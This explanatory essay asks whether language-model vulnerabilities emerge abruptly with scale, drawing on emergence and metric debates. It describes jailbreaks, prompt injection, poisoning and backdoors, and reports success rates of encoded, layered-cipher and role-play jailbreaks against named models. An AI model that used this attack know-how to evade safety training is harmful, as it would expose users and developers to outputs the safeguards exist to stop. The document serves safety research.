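# Do adversarial vulnerabilities in language models appear suddenly as models grow?

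## Attacks on language models, scale, and what counts as a sudden change

Adversarial vulnerabilities are weaknesses that let someone make a language model behave in ways its developer or user did not intend. Some abilities of these models, such as multi-digit arithmetic, were almost absent in smaller models and seemed to appear suddenly above a certain size. This raises the question of whether adversarial vulnerabilities appear in the same way.

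Developers can only test attacks on the models they already have, but many of their decisions concern the next, larger one. If vulnerability changes gradually with size, tests on a series of small models give a usable estimate for a large one, but if it can appear without warning, a good result on today's model is weak evidence about its successor. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will emerge when they train new models, and that it remains hard to predict whether safeguards will hold for more capable systems. This unpredictability does not show that the changes are sudden, since even a smooth trend can surprise people if nobody has measured it.

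### Four kinds of attack

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. For example, a developer might train a book-club assistant never to give away the ending of a novel, and a reader might get the ending anyway by presenting the request as a scene in a play.

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that a model processes, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. For example, a traveller asks an assistant to summarise a page of hotel reviews. One review contains a line that the traveller never saw, asking the assistant to praise a particular hotel, and the assistant praises it in the summary.

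Data poisoning means adding harmful examples to a model's training data to change its behaviour. For example, someone might publish hundreds of web pages crediting an imaginary baker with inventing the croissant, and a model that learns from those pages repeats the story.

A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen phrase, called the trigger. For example, a model could answer questions normally but reply in rhyme whenever a question contains one odd phrase. Testers who do not know the phrase will probably never see the rhymes.

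Jailbreaks and prompt injections take place while a model is in use and don't change it, whereas poisoning alters the model during training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, treats this as one of the major divisions in the field and traces the two kinds of attack to different causes. Attacks at the time of use often exploit the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can put instructions where the application expects data. Poisoning exploits developers' habit of collecting training text from public sources that anyone can edit. Neither cause obviously goes away as models grow, because a larger model still receives instructions and data through one channel and usually needs more training text.

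### Scale and scaling laws

The size of a language model has two common measures. One is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The other is its training compute, the total count of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in the training run. The quantity of training data, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), connects them: compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates these quantities to the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, give the best-known version, with N for parameters and D for tokens:

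L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the three terms are 1.69, 0.08 and 0.16, which add up to a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by only about 0.02. The gains are small but regular. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes how a developer can use that regularity to forecast the loss of a large run before paying for it, by fitting the law to many small, cheap runs.

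Parameter count and training compute can rank models in opposite orders. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as Meta's newer Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. But GPT-3 trained on only 300 billion tokens, while Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion. GPT-3 therefore used less than half as much compute, about 3 × 10²³ operations compared with 7 × 10²³. Anyone who claims that a weakness appears "at a certain scale" therefore has to specify whether they mean parameters or compute.

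### Emergent abilities

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but performance on particular tasks does not always improve as smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. They added that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted such an ability. Performance typically stays near random guessing until models reach a threshold scale, then climbs well above chance.

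Their plainest example is arithmetic. The test combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. The GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the score jumped at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models showed the same jump, but at 68 billion parameters and about 10²³ operations. The threshold thus depended partly on the model family, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Better data, for instance, might allow an ability to appear at a smaller size, they write. Van Duijn and colleagues also report the objection that such jumps may result from the choice of score.

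The definition needs care when applied to vulnerabilities instead of abilities. Random guessing gives a natural baseline on a multiple-choice test, but attacks have no such baseline because a model may give the forbidden answer without being attacked. A very small model may also be safe from an attack only because it cannot do what the attacker asks.

### Measuring the success of an attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeed. Researchers have to decide what counts as success and what counts as one attack.

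*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) uses two definitions of a successful attack. Most of its tests used classifiers, models that sort text into two groups such as spam and ordinary mail. An attack on a classifier succeeded if the model sorted an example correctly before the attack and wrongly afterwards. For open-ended answers, another language model judged whether the target had answered a harmful question, and the tests included only questions that the target had refused before the attack. Without that restriction, failures that the attack didn't cause would count as successes. But the restriction also means that the success rates for different models are based on different sets of questions. The smallest chat model, with 0.5 billion parameters, refused only about 56% of the harmful questions when nobody was attacking it, while the one with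 14 billion refused about 98%.

Researchers may report an attack's success rate per attempt, per prompt, or over several attempts. For example, a chart of prompt injection in Bengio and colleagues counts an attack as successful if it works within ten attempts. A model with a 20% attack success rate over ten attempts is much more resistant to attack than one with a 20% rate per attempt.

Percentages also compress differences near 0% and 100%. A rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% doubles an attacker's successes but is barely visible on an ordinary graph. Log-odds remove this compression. They are the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1−p), which is the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

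| Attack success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +2.20 |

On this scale, the step from 1% to 10% is slightly larger than the step from 50% to 90%, even though the second step covers more than four times as many percentage points. Howe and colleagues plot many of their results this way but use base-10 logarithms, so their values have to be multiplied by about 2.3 to match the table. Rates of exactly 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds. A measured rate of 0% seldom means that the true rate is zero, because no successes in 100 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

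### Three meanings of "abrupt"

People who say that a vulnerability appeared abruptly may mean that the curve is steep, with the success rate changing a great deal over a narrow range of model sizes. Steepness depends on the units of the graph. Suppose that every tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the odds of a successful attack by ten, so that odds of 1 to 100 become 1 to 10, then even, then 10 to 1. On a graph of log-odds against log model size, these four points form a straight line. As percentages, the success rates are 1%, 9%, 50% and 91%, and a reader who sees only these percentages will wrongly suspect that something special happened at the third model.

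They may instead mean that the change could not be predicted from smaller models, which is the sense Wei and colleagues use in their definition. Whether a change is sudden in this sense depends on the forecasting method, and a different method might have predicted it. In the example just given, extending a line through the log-odds of the first two models would have correctly predicted the third. A failed forecast also doesn't show that anything jumped, because a gradual change can be unexpected too. If a success rate drifts down over five model sizes and then drifts up, a line through the first five points would miss the turn. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats even the scaling laws for loss as local empirical models, because different ranges of scale can have different slopes. A forecast beyond the fitted range may therefore fail because the slope has changed.

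The strongest claim is that there is a true discontinuity, meaning that the behaviour is impossible below some model size and possible above it. Such cases exist, at least for abilities. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. This limit holds however the task is scored. The evidence for it comes from analysing how the model does the task, and a graph of test results could not have established it. Model families come in only a few sizes, and even Pythia, which Howe and colleagues used because it offers so many, has ten. Between any two neighbouring sizes, a steep smooth curve fits the results as well as a step does, so a claim of discontinuity needs a reason why the smaller model could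 not have shown the behaviour. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, take a similar position on emergence in general. They hold that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older sense from physics, and they look for a mechanism inside the model.

Vulnerability can also fall abruptly as models grow. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested whether instructions planted in documents could mislead models that rank them by relevance. In most settings, larger models were easier to mislead. In one setting, however, the attack worked 75.29% of the time on a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters but 3.34% of the time on the 1.7-billion-parameter version. The drop is also steep in log-odds, from about +1.1 to −3.4. Two models are too few to show whether it is a discontinuity.

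### Three horizontal axes

Many graphs of attack success rise from left to right and look alike even when their horizontal axes measure different things.

The evidence on how model scale affects vulnerability is mixed. When Howe and colleagues attacked Pythia models that had no safety training, the median success rate on film reviews was almost 100% for the smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, and under 20% for the one with 12 billion. On spam, the attack was more successful against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against the one with about 124 million.

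Attack effort is the number of attempts, amount of compute or number of harmful examples in the prompt that an attacker chooses to use against a fixed model. The same study found much cleaner curves along this axis, with success rising smoothly as the attacker used more compute. The two axes also interact. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found that the larger size gave strong protection against an attack that needs a lot of compute but hardly any against one that needs little. At 7 billion parameters, the low-compute attack was still 18 times as effective per unit of compute. Claims that larger models are safer, or less safe, are therefore incomplete unless they specify the attack effort.

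Mixing up these axes can create an apparent jump in vulnerability. Suppose attacks succeed on 10% of attempts against each of two models of different sizes, and the attempts are independent. A tester who tries the smaller model once per request and the larger one ten times per request will record success rates of about 10% and 65%. The graph will show a sharp rise with scale that comes entirely from the extra attempts.

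Poison dose is the absolute number of poisoned examples in the training data, but many discussions give the share instead. Vassilev, in a NIST slide presentation, says that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can induce failures. That share is 100 documents in a collection of ten million and 100,000 in one of ten billion. Larger models usually train on more data, so the distinction affects any forecast of their vulnerability. As training sets grow, an attacker has to plant more documents if success depends on the share, but not if it depends on the dose.

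Researchers hold three main views about how vulnerability relates to model size. On the threshold view, a vulnerability appears when models gain the capability that the attack relies on, so it can be missing at one size and present at the next. On the measurement view, vulnerability changes smoothly with scale, and the apparent jumps come from scores that count only complete success. On the third view, size matters less than how developers trained the model and how capable the attacker is relative to it.

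## The view that vulnerabilities arrive at capability thresholds

Some attacks work only on a model that has a particular skill. Suppose a reader asks the book-club assistant for the novel's ending, but writes the question in a code. A model that cannot read the code replies with nonsense, so the ending stays secret. A more capable model whose defences are no weaker can read the question, and it may answer because its safety training included no questions in that code.

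The best reason to expect sudden vulnerabilities is that a skill that appears abruptly would make the attacks that depend on it possible just as abruptly. This argument applies to more than encoded attacks. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour, needs a model that can learn from the examples. An attack that spreads a request over several messages needs a model that can keep track of the conversation. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, write that encoded and multi-message attacks work only on models "past a certain capability threshold". People also often cite a prompt-injection task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse.

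### Two ways safety training can fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, asked why jailbreaks work on models that developers have trained to refuse. They proposed two causes.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, it might contain a harmless-looking instruction that the model cannot follow if it refuses. The exact wording matters, since one such prompt worked on 22% of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, but on only 6% after the researchers replaced its key phrase with a neutral one.

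The other cause is mismatched generalization. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a huge range of text and picks up skills that nobody planned, such as reading rare languages and codes. Safety training uses much less data and covers fewer situations, so the model can understand some harmful requests that it has never learned to refuse.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued that larger models and more data would not fix either problem. Competing objectives come from what training rewards, regardless of model size. Mismatched generalization could even get worse, because safety training has to cover every new skill a model gains in pretraining. Skills also combine, and the number of combinations grows faster than the number of skills. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as capable as the model they protect, since a filter that cannot decode a message,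 for instance, cannot detect a harmful request in it.

Later evidence suggests the gap can widen with size but doesn't have to. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two ways of safety-training Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With a standard method, which teaches a model to prefer better answers to worse ones, the larger models were much less safe. With a staged version of that method, all three sizes were about equally safe, and attacks succeeded 8–12% of the time. On unfamiliar harmful prompts, the staged version reduced harmful responses by 1.6 percentage points in the smallest model and by 29 points in the largest. The experiment used one training run per setting, so the exact numbers may not hold up.

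Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested the mismatch idea more directly by combining attack techniques that a model mostly resisted one at a time. The combined attacks succeeded in five of seven categories of harm, up from one. This fits mismatched generalization, but they attacked only one model, with 20 billion parameters, so the result can't show whether size matters.

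### What the studies of encoded requests found

The original evidence that such weaknesses appear with scale came from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the more capable GPT-4. OpenAI has not published the size of either. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt sent both models 32 harmful requests in a common computer encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with one request, refused two and gave unclear answers to the other 29, mostly because it could not understand them. GPT-4 complied with 11 requests, refused 21 and gave no unclear answers.

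GPT-4 therefore had a weakness that GPT-3.5 Turbo lacked, but it was not more vulnerable overall. One popular role-play prompt worked on 97% of the requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4. Another worked on 97% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 50% for GPT-4. The new skill changed which attacks worked, but an attacker who tried every attack tested could already succeed on all 32 requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the same was true of GPT-4.

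Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt also predicted that later models would read more codes, giving the example of a simple code that GPT-4 could not follow reliably but GPT-5 might. Handa, Zhang and colleagues found in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) that GPT-4o, which came before GPT-5, could already decode 98% of requests in that code. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reported that o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, recovered over 97% of the text in all but one of the encodings tested.

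Handa and colleagues are the main source for the claim that more capable models are more vulnerable to complex codes. They sent 50 harmful requests to four models and used another language model to judge whether the answers were unsafe. The table compares per-request success rates for an easy encoding and the two-layer encoding that worked best on GPT-4o.

| Model | Easy: decoded | Easy: ASR | Layered: decoded | Layered: ASR |
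|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 88% | 0% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% | 54% | 8% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92% | 66% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 40% | 92% | 78% |

The rise from 40% to 78% that people quote from this study is between an easier and a harder encoding on GPT-4o, not between a smaller and a larger model. The 78% comes from the best of twelve layered versions, and the worst succeeded on only 8% of requests. GPT-4o was the only model that could read the layers, so the claim about more capable models is based on one example.

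The layered attack also worked on the other three models. It succeeded on 46% of requests to the smaller Llama model, even though that model decoded none of them. Handa and colleagues suggest that a model can sometimes work out a request from fragments. But their prompts also included a sentence that nudged the model towards answering. With that sentence and no encoding, the smaller Llama model gave unsafe answers to 66% of the requests, while GPT-4o gave none. The Llama results may therefore be due more to weak refusals than to the models understanding any of the encoded text.

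With the easy encoding, which all four models could usually read, GPT-4o was the hardest to attack and the smallest Llama model was the easiest. Once models could read the request, better safety training seems to have mattered more than a better ability to read it.

Newer models show the same mixture. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested an encoded attack with only five samples per model. The attack worked on several newer models, but three older or smaller ones produced only gibberish. *Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025) compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Overall attack success rates were close, at 45.5% for ordinary models and 42.5% for reasoning models, but one complex attack succeeded 63% of the time against the reasoning models and 31% against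 the others.

### Understanding a request and complying with it

These results are easier to interpret if success has two parts. The model has to understand the request, and then it has to comply:

P(success) = P(understands) × P(complies, given that it understands)

The formula holds as long as a model that doesn't understand a request never gives a harmful answer to it. The Llama results above suggest this assumption is only roughly true. The following numbers are invented to show how the two parts can interact across four models of increasing capability.

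| Model | P(understands) | P(complies, given understanding) | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.60 | 1.2% |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 15% |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18% |
| D | 0.98 | 0.05 | 4.9% |

Each model has better safety training than the last, so compliance falls at every step. The attack still becomes about twelve times as successful between A and B, because understanding rises fifteenfold while compliance falls only slightly. Between C and D, understanding is already near its maximum, so the fall in compliance makes the attack less successful. Someone who tested only model A would probably think the attack harmless, and after testing B would predict that model D is very vulnerable.

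In this example, the jump from 1.2% to 15% comes from a smooth improvement in reading, so nothing here requires a threshold. The log-odds of understanding rise steadily from −3.9 to −0.8 to +2.2, then more slowly to +3.9.

Gibbs and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, labelling by hand whether each model had understood an encoded request and whether it had complied. When the whole request came in a single message, GPT-3.5 understood the smallest share of requests, 25%, and Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B understood the largest, 93.5%. These single-message attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time overall and 28.7% of the time when the model had understood. Those rates were 24.1% and 36.1% when the researchers split the request over several messages.

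One of their comparisons shows how similar overall success rates can hide differences in the two parts. When the request was split over several messages, a harder variant of the attack succeeded 23.7% of the time and the easier one 24.5%. Among the requests that models understood, however, the harder variant succeeded 54.1% of the time and the easier one 26.7%. Models understood the harder variant less often, which cancelled out its advantage. If later models understand it more often and safety training does not improve, its overall success rate will rise.

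Real models also show signs of the fall at the end of the invented example. In 2023, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests in the common encoding. A year later, Handa and colleagues found that GPT-4o decoded every request in the same encoding but complied with only 10%. The two studies used different prompts and judged the answers differently, so the size of the fall is uncertain. Handa and colleagues take the fall as a sign that developers had added well-known encodings to their safety training.

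An attacker can respond by choosing a harder encoding. Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, studied encodings whose difficulty they could adjust in small steps. They point out that earlier attacks each used a fixed encoding, which produced abrupt gaps between models that could read it and models that could not. When they adjusted the difficulty, a model's vulnerability changed smoothly, rising and then falling as the encoding became harder. The model recognised and refused requests in the easiest encodings and responded to the hardest with gibberish. The most effective difficulty was higher for more capable models. A model that resists one encoding may therefore still be vulnerable to a slightly harder one.

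Huang and colleagues go further and claim that these attacks get stronger with scale. They base this on a test of 35 harmful requests, with up to six attempts at each, in which the most capable model in a family had the highest peak success rate. Their larger test, of 320 requests, supports the claim less. With up to 20 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 82.1% of requests to Claude 3 Haiku, 78.1% to the more capable Claude 3 Opus and 86.3% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It succeeded on 64.1% of requests to GPT-4o mini with up to 36 attempts, and on 59.1% to the full GPT-4o with up to 40.

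They also doubt that mismatched generalization explains the attack. They think a difficult encoding uses up so much of a model's limited computation that the model does everything else worse, including recognising harmful requests. Scores on a general-knowledge test did fall steadily as the encoding became harder. But harder encodings are also less like anything in safety training, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. As a defence, adding encoded examples to safety training would help more if the problem is a gap in coverage than if it is overload.

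### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A success rate counts harmful answers without measuring how useful they are. A jailbreak can get past a model's refusals but leave it unable to answer well. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss the jailbreak tax and defines it as the fraction of its normal accuracy that a model loses when jailbroken. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is 25%.

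In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in five of Anthropic's Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from five tests, mostly in biology. The average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five, and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 when it could think for as long as possible before answering.

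For the 19 jailbreaks that used encodings, the loss shrank gradually from the weakest model to the strongest. For most of the others, such as role-play, it dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model, Claude Sonnet 4, and then stayed below 10%. The threshold view predicts nearly the reverse, since encoded requests depend most obviously on a special skill and so should have shown the sharp change. Reading skill did matter, but its effect was gradual. Opus 4.5 could decode several encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not, and models that decoded more also answered more accurately.

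If jailbreaking reduces a model's accuracy less, the potential harm increases even if the attack success rate never changes. Suppose jailbreaks get past the refusals of both Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on 10% of attempts, so a chart of success rates would show the two models as equally vulnerable. On GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test, Zhu and colleagues found that Haiku 4.5 answered 39.1% of questions correctly when jailbroken and Opus 4.6, with maximum thinking, answered 87.3%. An attacker would then get a correct answer from 3.9% of attempts on Haiku 4.5 and 8.7% on Opus 4.6. Part of this difference exists because Opus 4.6 is more accurate without a jailbreak, scoring 92.4% compared with 64.6% for Haiku 4.5. The rest exists because Opus 4.6 kept about 94% of its normal score when jailbroken, while Haiku 4.5 kept about 61%.

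Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size when they tested Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The larger models lost no less accuracy than the smaller ones. The two studies may disagree because they used different attacks. Some of the largest losses in the Nikolić study came from attacks in which a second language model rewrote the prompt. If the rewriting garbles a question, even a more capable target model cannot recover what is missing. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates, which leave the whole question in the prompt for the target to find.

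The later study also has limits. All five models came from one developer, and most of the jailbreaks do not get past the filters on Anthropic's deployed models. The questions were also short, and in a preliminary test on longer research tasks, a version of Opus 4.6 lost an average of 40% of its normal score when jailbroken.

### Whether the needed ability arrives suddenly

On the threshold view, some attacks work only if a model has a certain ability, and this ability appears abruptly as models grow. The first claim is plainly true, but there is little evidence for the second.

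Where researchers have measured the ability across several models, it often grows in moderate steps. In the single-message tests by Gibbs and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku understood 52% of encoded requests, Claude 3 Sonnet 72% and Claude 3 Opus 94%, or 0.1, 1.0 and 2.7 in log-odds. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model understood 67% and the 70-billion-parameter one 94%. GPT-4o understood only 52%, although it is newer than GPT-4, which understood 77%. Each figure comes from about 50 requests, so small differences between them mean little.

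Robot planning, another complex skill, shows a similar pattern. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models and fitted a straight line relating their ability to make workable plans to the logarithm of their size. Awareness of danger also improved with size, but only about 17% as fast. The models were not under attack, but the result shows how a gap between ability and caution can widen without a sudden change in either.

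Parameter count is also a poor guide to where a threshold might lie. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) tested attacks that alter individual characters in a prompt. The attacks succeeded 78.0% of the time on a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, 40.0% on one with 8 billion and 78.5% on one with 14 billion, a pattern that no single size threshold could produce.

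Most of the apparent thresholds come from comparing two or three models, which is too few to distinguish a sudden change from a steep but smooth one. This is true of the comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and of the sharp drop between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4. Rivasseau used five samples per model, so the reported zeros are consistent with true success rates of up to about 45%, although the gibberish makes the zeros more convincing.

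A proper test would use many sizes of one model family, all with the same training data and safety training. Researchers would measure how well each model understands harmless encoded text and how often it complies with harmful requests, then plot each measure against model size. None of the studies of encoded requests did this.

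## The view that sudden jumps come from how success is measured

Even when researchers compare many models trained the same way, a poorly chosen score can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that this had happened with emergent abilities. They accepted that larger models do better on tasks such as arithmetic, but thought researchers had often chosen scores that have this effect and had tested the smaller models on too few questions to notice that those models could sometimes succeed. Attack studies mostly use scores of the same kind, so some apparently sudden vulnerabilities may have the same cause.

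### How a smooth improvement becomes a jump

The argument starts from the scaling laws. Suppose that a model's loss per token falls smoothly with its number of parameters, N:

loss = (N / c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. The chance of getting one token right is therefore

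p = exp(−loss)

This chance rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that a researcher gives a mark only if the whole answer is right, a score known as exact match. If the answer has L tokens and mistakes on different tokens are independent, then

chance of an exact match = p^L

The table works this out for an answer of 20 tokens, taking four models of increasing size.

| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
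|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 0.2 |

Accuracy per token rises by about a quarter from the first model to the last, while exact match rises about seventyfold. Longer answers exaggerate the effect. If the answer were 100 tokens long, the first three models would all score below 1% and the fourth would score 37%, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. A researcher who counted wrong tokens instead would see errors fall steadily.

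Small tests make the jump look sharper. On a test of 50 questions, the lowest score above zero is 2%. The first model in the table has a 56% chance of getting all 50 wrong, and a researcher who saw this would probably report that the model lacked the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues add that researchers often test too few large models to see the shape of the curve where it rises.

Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps even though they don't require long answers. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other, and 0 otherwise. If the probability of the correct option rises from 30% to 34% while that of the most likely wrong option falls from 33% to 31%, the score changes from 0 to 1. The Brier score is a continuous alternative that measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

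The formula for exact match is an approximation, because a model that gets one token wrong is often more likely to get the next one wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this but say the formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves.

### Their tests on arithmetic and BIG-Bench

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this view on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. On answers of four or five digits, exact-match accuracy rose sharply at the largest size. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same answers showed smooth improvement. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

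Schaeffer and colleagues drew their other main evidence from BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. In another researcher's hand-compiled list of claimed emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under either exact match or the multiple-choice score. That percentage is weaker evidence than it seems, since people would make more claims of every kind using popular scores. In a more direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models seemed to show emergence and replaced the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

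The researchers also created jumps on purpose in image networks, where they knew of no reports of emergence. They trained small networks to reconstruct pictures, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

This shows that a threshold metric is enough to produce a jump, but it doesn't show that every jump has this cause. Schaeffer and colleagues say explicitly that they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

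### Disputes about the curves

Berti and colleagues reject much of this reanalysis. They point out that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to grade arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. This is a fair objection to what the score means, but a weaker one to the claim about forecasting, because someone who can predict accuracy per digit can estimate from that how often the whole answer will be right.

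They also object to a graph by Schaeffer and colleagues whose logarithmic vertical axis makes the curves look gentle, although accuracy on the longer answers rises from under 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size. The rise is steep, but it could still be predictable.

Berti and colleagues give three-digit addition as an example of a sudden breakthrough. A model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. In log-odds, these scores are −4.6, −2.4 and +1.4. A straight line through the first two, plotted against the logarithm of model size, would predict about 99% for the largest model, which is higher than its actual score. Two points are a poor basis for a forecast, but anyone who drew this line would have expected the largest model to be able to add.

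Berti and colleagues have a stronger objection to the BIG-Bench count. Schaeffer and colleagues flagged possible emergence with a score that divides the total range of a model family's results by the typical difference between neighbouring model sizes, and according to Berti and colleagues, they counted only scores above 100. Results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% score only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump. The finding that few metrics show emergence therefore depends partly on the choice of cut-off, which is the same kind of choice that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise.

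Some jumps also appear under scores that give partial credit. Berti and colleagues list four tasks where this happens, including naming chemical elements and translating French into English. The translation task is a weak example because its score, BLEU, can fall to zero when a translation shares no run of four words with the reference text. Schaeffer and colleagues classify BLEU as a discontinuous metric for that reason.

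### Tipping points in training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pose a more serious challenge in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them repeatedly during training. They plotted each result against the model's loss at that point instead of its size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

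On eight of the twelve tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were school and professional exams and mathematical word problems in both languages, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two sets of exams with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and found the same turning point.

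Performance rose gradually after the turning point rather than jumping, but the rise would still have been hard to forecast. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens each. All of them scored close to chance on the four hard tests, so anyone extending a line through those results would have predicted no improvement.

Du and colleagues also explain how a continuous metric can show progress where there is none. On a question with four options, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives each option 25% gets 0.75. Neither picks the right answer more often than chance, so a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 shows only that a model has learned to spread its confidence across the options. Du and colleagues think this accounts for the smooth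 LaMDA curves, since by their calculation only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. That calculation relies on an assumption about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the scores.

If a vulnerability depends on a skill with such a tipping point, it could also appear in a small model trained long enough to reach the same loss as a larger one. However, the value of 2.2 does not transfer to other models, because loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens.

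### Results that depend on the random seed

Most scaling graphs show one trained model at each size. Training involves chance, because a random seed sets the model's starting values and the order of its data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when researchers repeat the training many times.

Researchers trained very small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 random seeds at each model size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly could not. As model size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of runs that succeeded mostly rose gradually. The same split appeared in a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so it did not result from using a pass/fail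 threshold.

Larger models showed a similar split. Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomly reset their last layers 80 times, and trained them further on news articles mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, some of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. The rest scored at least 25%, the rate for guessing. All the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around 25% or higher. The smaller models also formed separate groups when measured by loss. The experiment only approximates repeated training because every run began with mostly the same weights, and the groups differed largely in whether they followed the answer format.

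These results give some support to both sides. A single run can jump, even on a continuous metric, while the probability of success changes smoothly. There also seems to be a minimum size. Transformers with one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a graph of single runs would have put the threshold in the wrong place.

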